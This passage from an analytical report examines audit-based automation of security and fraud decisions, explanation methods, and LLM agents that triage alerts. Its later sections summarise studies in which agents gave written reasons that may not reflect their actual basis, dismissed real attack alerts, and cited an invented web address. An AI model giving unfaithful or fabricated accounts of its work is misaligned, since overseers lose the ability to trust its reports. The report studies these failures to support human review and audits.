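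Raising the audit rate can reduce human review at first and then increase it. For online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. Most payments remain unauthorised when there are too few audits, but too many audits use up the time that automation saves. Workloads can also peak well above the average. In some hours, reviewers had to handle every card payment.

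Late outcomes and drift sharply reduce automation. With a fifth of the Bitcoin transactions audited, the automated share fell from 75.3% when outcomes were immediate to 42.4% when they were seven periods late. For online payments, allowing for drift of 0.05 percentage points a day cut the automated share from 84.4% to 5.4%, and allowing for 0.2 points cut it to zero.

If the allowance for drift is too small, the procedure can authorise an action whose error rate is above the limit. In one simulation, drift had pushed the true error rate slightly above the limit. With no allowance, the procedure wrongly authorised the action up to 99.96% of the time. With half the correct allowance, the figure was up to 61%, and with the correct allowance it was about 4%. Deng tried to estimate suitable allowances from the earlier part of each dataset, but there were too few audits to give a useful answer.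 The organisation therefore has to use its judgement to set the allowance, and should do so before looking at the audit errors.

The limits are also based on the number of payments, not their value. Among approved card payments, the share of money lost to fraud was about three times the share of payments that were fraudulent. Deng simulated the audits, so the figures do not show how real reviewers would perform.

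### Explanations as automatic holds

An explanation can't authorise a class of actions, but it might make the class safer by taking some cases out of it. Software would compute the attribution just before the action and hold the case for a person if something looks wrong. Three rules seem plausible:

| Hold the action if | What could go wrong | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| The top features are known artefacts | The rule misses artefacts that nobody has found yet | Rescore the case without those features |
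| The attribution is unstable | The block may be right although its explanation varies | See whether retrained versions of the model would also block |
| The attribution resembles no past confirmed case | New attacks wait for a person, while familiar false alarms pass | Compare the event itself with past real and false alerts |

The artefact rule has the clearest logic. But if the country service failed, the rule would hold every block until the service recovered, because no login can reach 0.8 without the country input. Turning off automatic blocking during the outage would have the same effect without requiring an attribution. The rule is more useful for a model with hundreds of features, a few of which are suspect.

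An unstable explanation is a weaker reason to hold an action, because KernelSHAP's values can vary from run to run while the score stays at 1.0. In Tolay's tests, explanations were also less stable for attacks than for legitimate traffic, so holding actions for this reason could delay the response to attacks, which needs to be fast.

The resemblance rule would not protect the employee on holiday, whose alert has the same attribution as a confirmed intruder's. The rule makes more sense for irreversible actions, where it is worth waiting for someone to review an unfamiliar case.

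A company can test any of these rules on past blocks it has already audited. Suppose 50 of 1,000 blocks were wrong, and a rule would have held 100 for review, including 20 of the wrong ones. The error rate among blocks applied without review would fall from 5% to 3.3%. The company should also test holding the 100 blocks with the lowest scores. If that catches 20 wrong blocks too, the attribution has added nothing. The company should choose the rule on one set of audits and measure its error rate on another, because the rate will look too low on the audits used to choose it.

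### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin proposes using a model that people can understand in the first place, which would make many of these checks unnecessary. She argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand.

For example, the company could replace its formula with the rule "block the login if the failed-login rate and the country input are both at least 0.9". The formula gives any such login at least 0.81, so the rule blocks only logins that the formula would also block. The rule is then the exact reason for each block, so nobody has to choose a baseline or divide a joint effect between the inputs. An engineer can also check the whole rule before anyone uses it.

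The rule would still block the employee on holiday. The company needs the same random audits as before, because reading a model can reveal that it relies on something foolish but not how often its sensible-looking rules are wrong in practice.

A readable model may also allow less automation. When Deng replaced XGBoost with logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature and is much easier to read, the automated share fell from 84.4% to 35.6% for online payments and from 81.3% to 36.4% for Bitcoin transactions. The fall for card payments was smaller, from 67.4% to 52.7%. Deng did not try to build the best possible readable model, so this is not a fair test of Rudin's claim. But it suggests that a good way to compare candidate models is by how many cases each could handle without review at the same error limit.

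### Written reasons from language-model agents

Some systems now give alerts to an agent, a language model that searches logs and other records, reaches a verdict and writes down its reasons. Those reasons can include evidence that no attribution contains, such as a travel booking. But unlike an attribution, which comes from a fixed calculation on the alerting model's scores, the reasons are text that the agent generates along with its verdict. They may leave out what actually led to the verdict, and a reader can't tell from the text alone.

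Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, combined the two kinds of explanation. An XGBoost model scored simulated mobile payments, and an agent investigated uncertain cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could look up the payment, its score and the five largest SHAP values, the accounts involved and the most similar past cases. On 60 cases, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for simply calling every score of 0.5 or more fraud.

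The agent and the classifier disagreed on eight cases, and the agent was wrong on six of them. Its reasons were usually coherent. In one case, a payment of 411,566.70 had a score of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values pointed towards fraud. The agent called the score the strongest evidence but judged the payment legitimate because the most similar past case was. It gave the same kind of reason in all eight disagreements, which is another reason to be wary of relying on resemblance to past cases.

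Sharma then tried sending a case to a person whenever the agent disagreed with a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. This rule escalated two cases, both agent errors. But Sharma designed the rule after seeing the same 60 cases. Even if the person got both right, the total would be 41 correct, compared with 43 for the classifier alone. The agent and the classifier disagreed on only eight cases, so chance could explain the agent's worse result. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the agent's verdict just because it comes with an explanation.

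Checking that the agent cites real evidence is not enough either. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models judge security alerts in a simulated company and list the events behind each verdict. Every event they cited was in the evidence. Yet Gemini 4, Google's current model, dismissed 21 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack, and a smaller Gemini model dismissed 31.

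In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five common agent designs on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

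Asking an agent to check its own reasoning made its verdicts less accurate overall. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts on review but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. For most of the changes in the first design, the agent had found no new evidence and only reinterpreted what it had.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement, but they tested the system on the same alerts that had exposed the failures it was designed to fix, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The five original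 designs also used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, so current agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Making written reasons checkable

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysts at a large university used on real alerts. The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst decided what to do. At first the agent described its search results in words, and the analysts hardly used it, even though the descriptions were correct. They used it more after the developers added screenshots of the original pages. An analyst could check a statement against a screenshot at a glance, and the language model could not invent the screenshots because the software took them.

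Across 108 alerts, analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. Analysts often had information the agent lacked. For example, 15 of the alerts it marked uncertain came from a type of network tunnel that students at the university commonly set up. In one case, the agent reported a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst found the error by asking where the address had come from. The agent could read records but not change anything, so its mistakes could waste time but not lock anyone out.

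These results are encouraging for agents as assistants, but they don't show how accurate the verdicts were, because nobody judged the alerts independently and the analysts chose which ones to give the agent.

Written reasons may also only repeat the alert in different words. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "alert parroting" and measures how many relevant facts an agent finds that the alert did not contain. The paper's own agent, built at Amazon Web Services, found about 42% of the new facts that experts expected for real incidents. It recognised 97.1% of real incidents and 73.4% of false alarms.

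Those rates may not be high enough to act on, because 60% of the test set was real incidents. In the base-rate example, an agent with the same rates would confirm 96 of the 99 real attacks and about 266 of the 1,000 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the alerts it confirmed would be real.

A company that wants to rely on written reasons can make four checks:

- Trace every stated fact to a stored record, ideally with software that rejects any fact without one.
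- Count the facts that were not already in the alert.
- Remove the fact that the agent calls decisive and run it again. If the verdict stays the same, that fact probably wasn't the reason.
- Audit a random sample of verdicts, including dismissals, whatever the quality of the reasons.

### Acting on an agent's verdict

In November 2026, Canale simulated two policies for responding to alerts. One had a person review every alert. The other isolated an account or machine as soon as an agent called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alerts the agent called benign, and sent the rest to a person.

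| | A person reviews every alert | The agent's verdict triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic action was faster but contained about half as many attacks, mainly because the agent closed alerts about real attacks. The two policies' times cover different sets of attacks, so the gain in speed may partly reflect which attacks the agent recognised. The automatic policy also took 16 actions a day, 2 of which (12.5%) hit harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this error rate only to about 9%, so the agent's stated confidence could not be used in place of a measured error rate.

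Canale got better results by limiting in advance what the agent could decide. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the agent could close other alerts only if its confidence was at least 0.9. The system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the agent's output. The agent closed the alerts for none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, it closed the alerts for 4 of 23 attacks.

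Closing an alert is also an action, and a company can easily set the wrong limit for it. If only 0.5% of alerts are real attacks, an agent that closes every alert is wrong 0.5% of the time and would meet a 1% error limit. The company therefore also needs to limit the share of real attacks that the agent closes, and it needs confirmed attacks to measure that share.

### A decision table for the login model

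The right error limit depends on two costs. Let W be the harm of a wrong block and D the harm of leaving an intruder logged in until a person can review the alert. Blocking at once does less harm on average than waiting if the share of wrong blocks is below

D / (D + W)

In an invented example, an hour's delay in stopping an intruder costs $2,000, and an hour's lockout costs an office worker $50. The limit is then about 98%, so even a detector with 9% precision could block. If the person locked out is a doctor who needs patient records, and the hospital puts the harm at $20,000, the limit falls to about 9%. A limit of 1% would be right if a wrong block were 99 times as harmful as the delay. A company may well choose a stricter limit than the formula gives, because wrong blocks repeatedly harm the same people, such as staff who travel.

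| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Harm of waiting | Audit evidence needed | Reasons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the alert up the analysts' list | Yes, easily | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Small | A test on past alerts | None |
| Ask the user for a second proof of identity | Yes, the user can | A minute's delay | High | A rough estimate of how many legitimate users it would interrupt | One line to the user |
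| Block an office worker for an hour | Yes, it ends by itself | An hour's work | High | Continuing random audits, with an allowance for age (299 clean ones for a 1% limit) | A message saying what led to the block and how to appeal |
| Block a doctor on duty for an hour | The block, but not the lost hour | Possibly a patient's health | High | Separate audits of clinical accounts; until then, a person decides | The same message, plus a phone number that someone answers |
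| Delete the account's credentials | No | Days of work, perhaps lost data | Small once a block is in place | A person decides, whatever the audits show | Evidence from outside the model, which the person has checked |
| Close the alert as harmless | Only if someone reopens it | An intruder stays in | Small | Random audits of closed alerts, and a limit on missed attacks | Facts that a reviewer can trace to records |

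Where the law gives people a right to reasons, the company has to provide them whatever the table suggests.

The company can also work through the rows in order. When a login scores 1.0, it can ask for a second proof of identity straight away and block the account for an hour if the user doesn't provide it. The block keeps any intruder out, so waiting does little further harm and an analyst has time to phone the employee before anyone deletes a credential.
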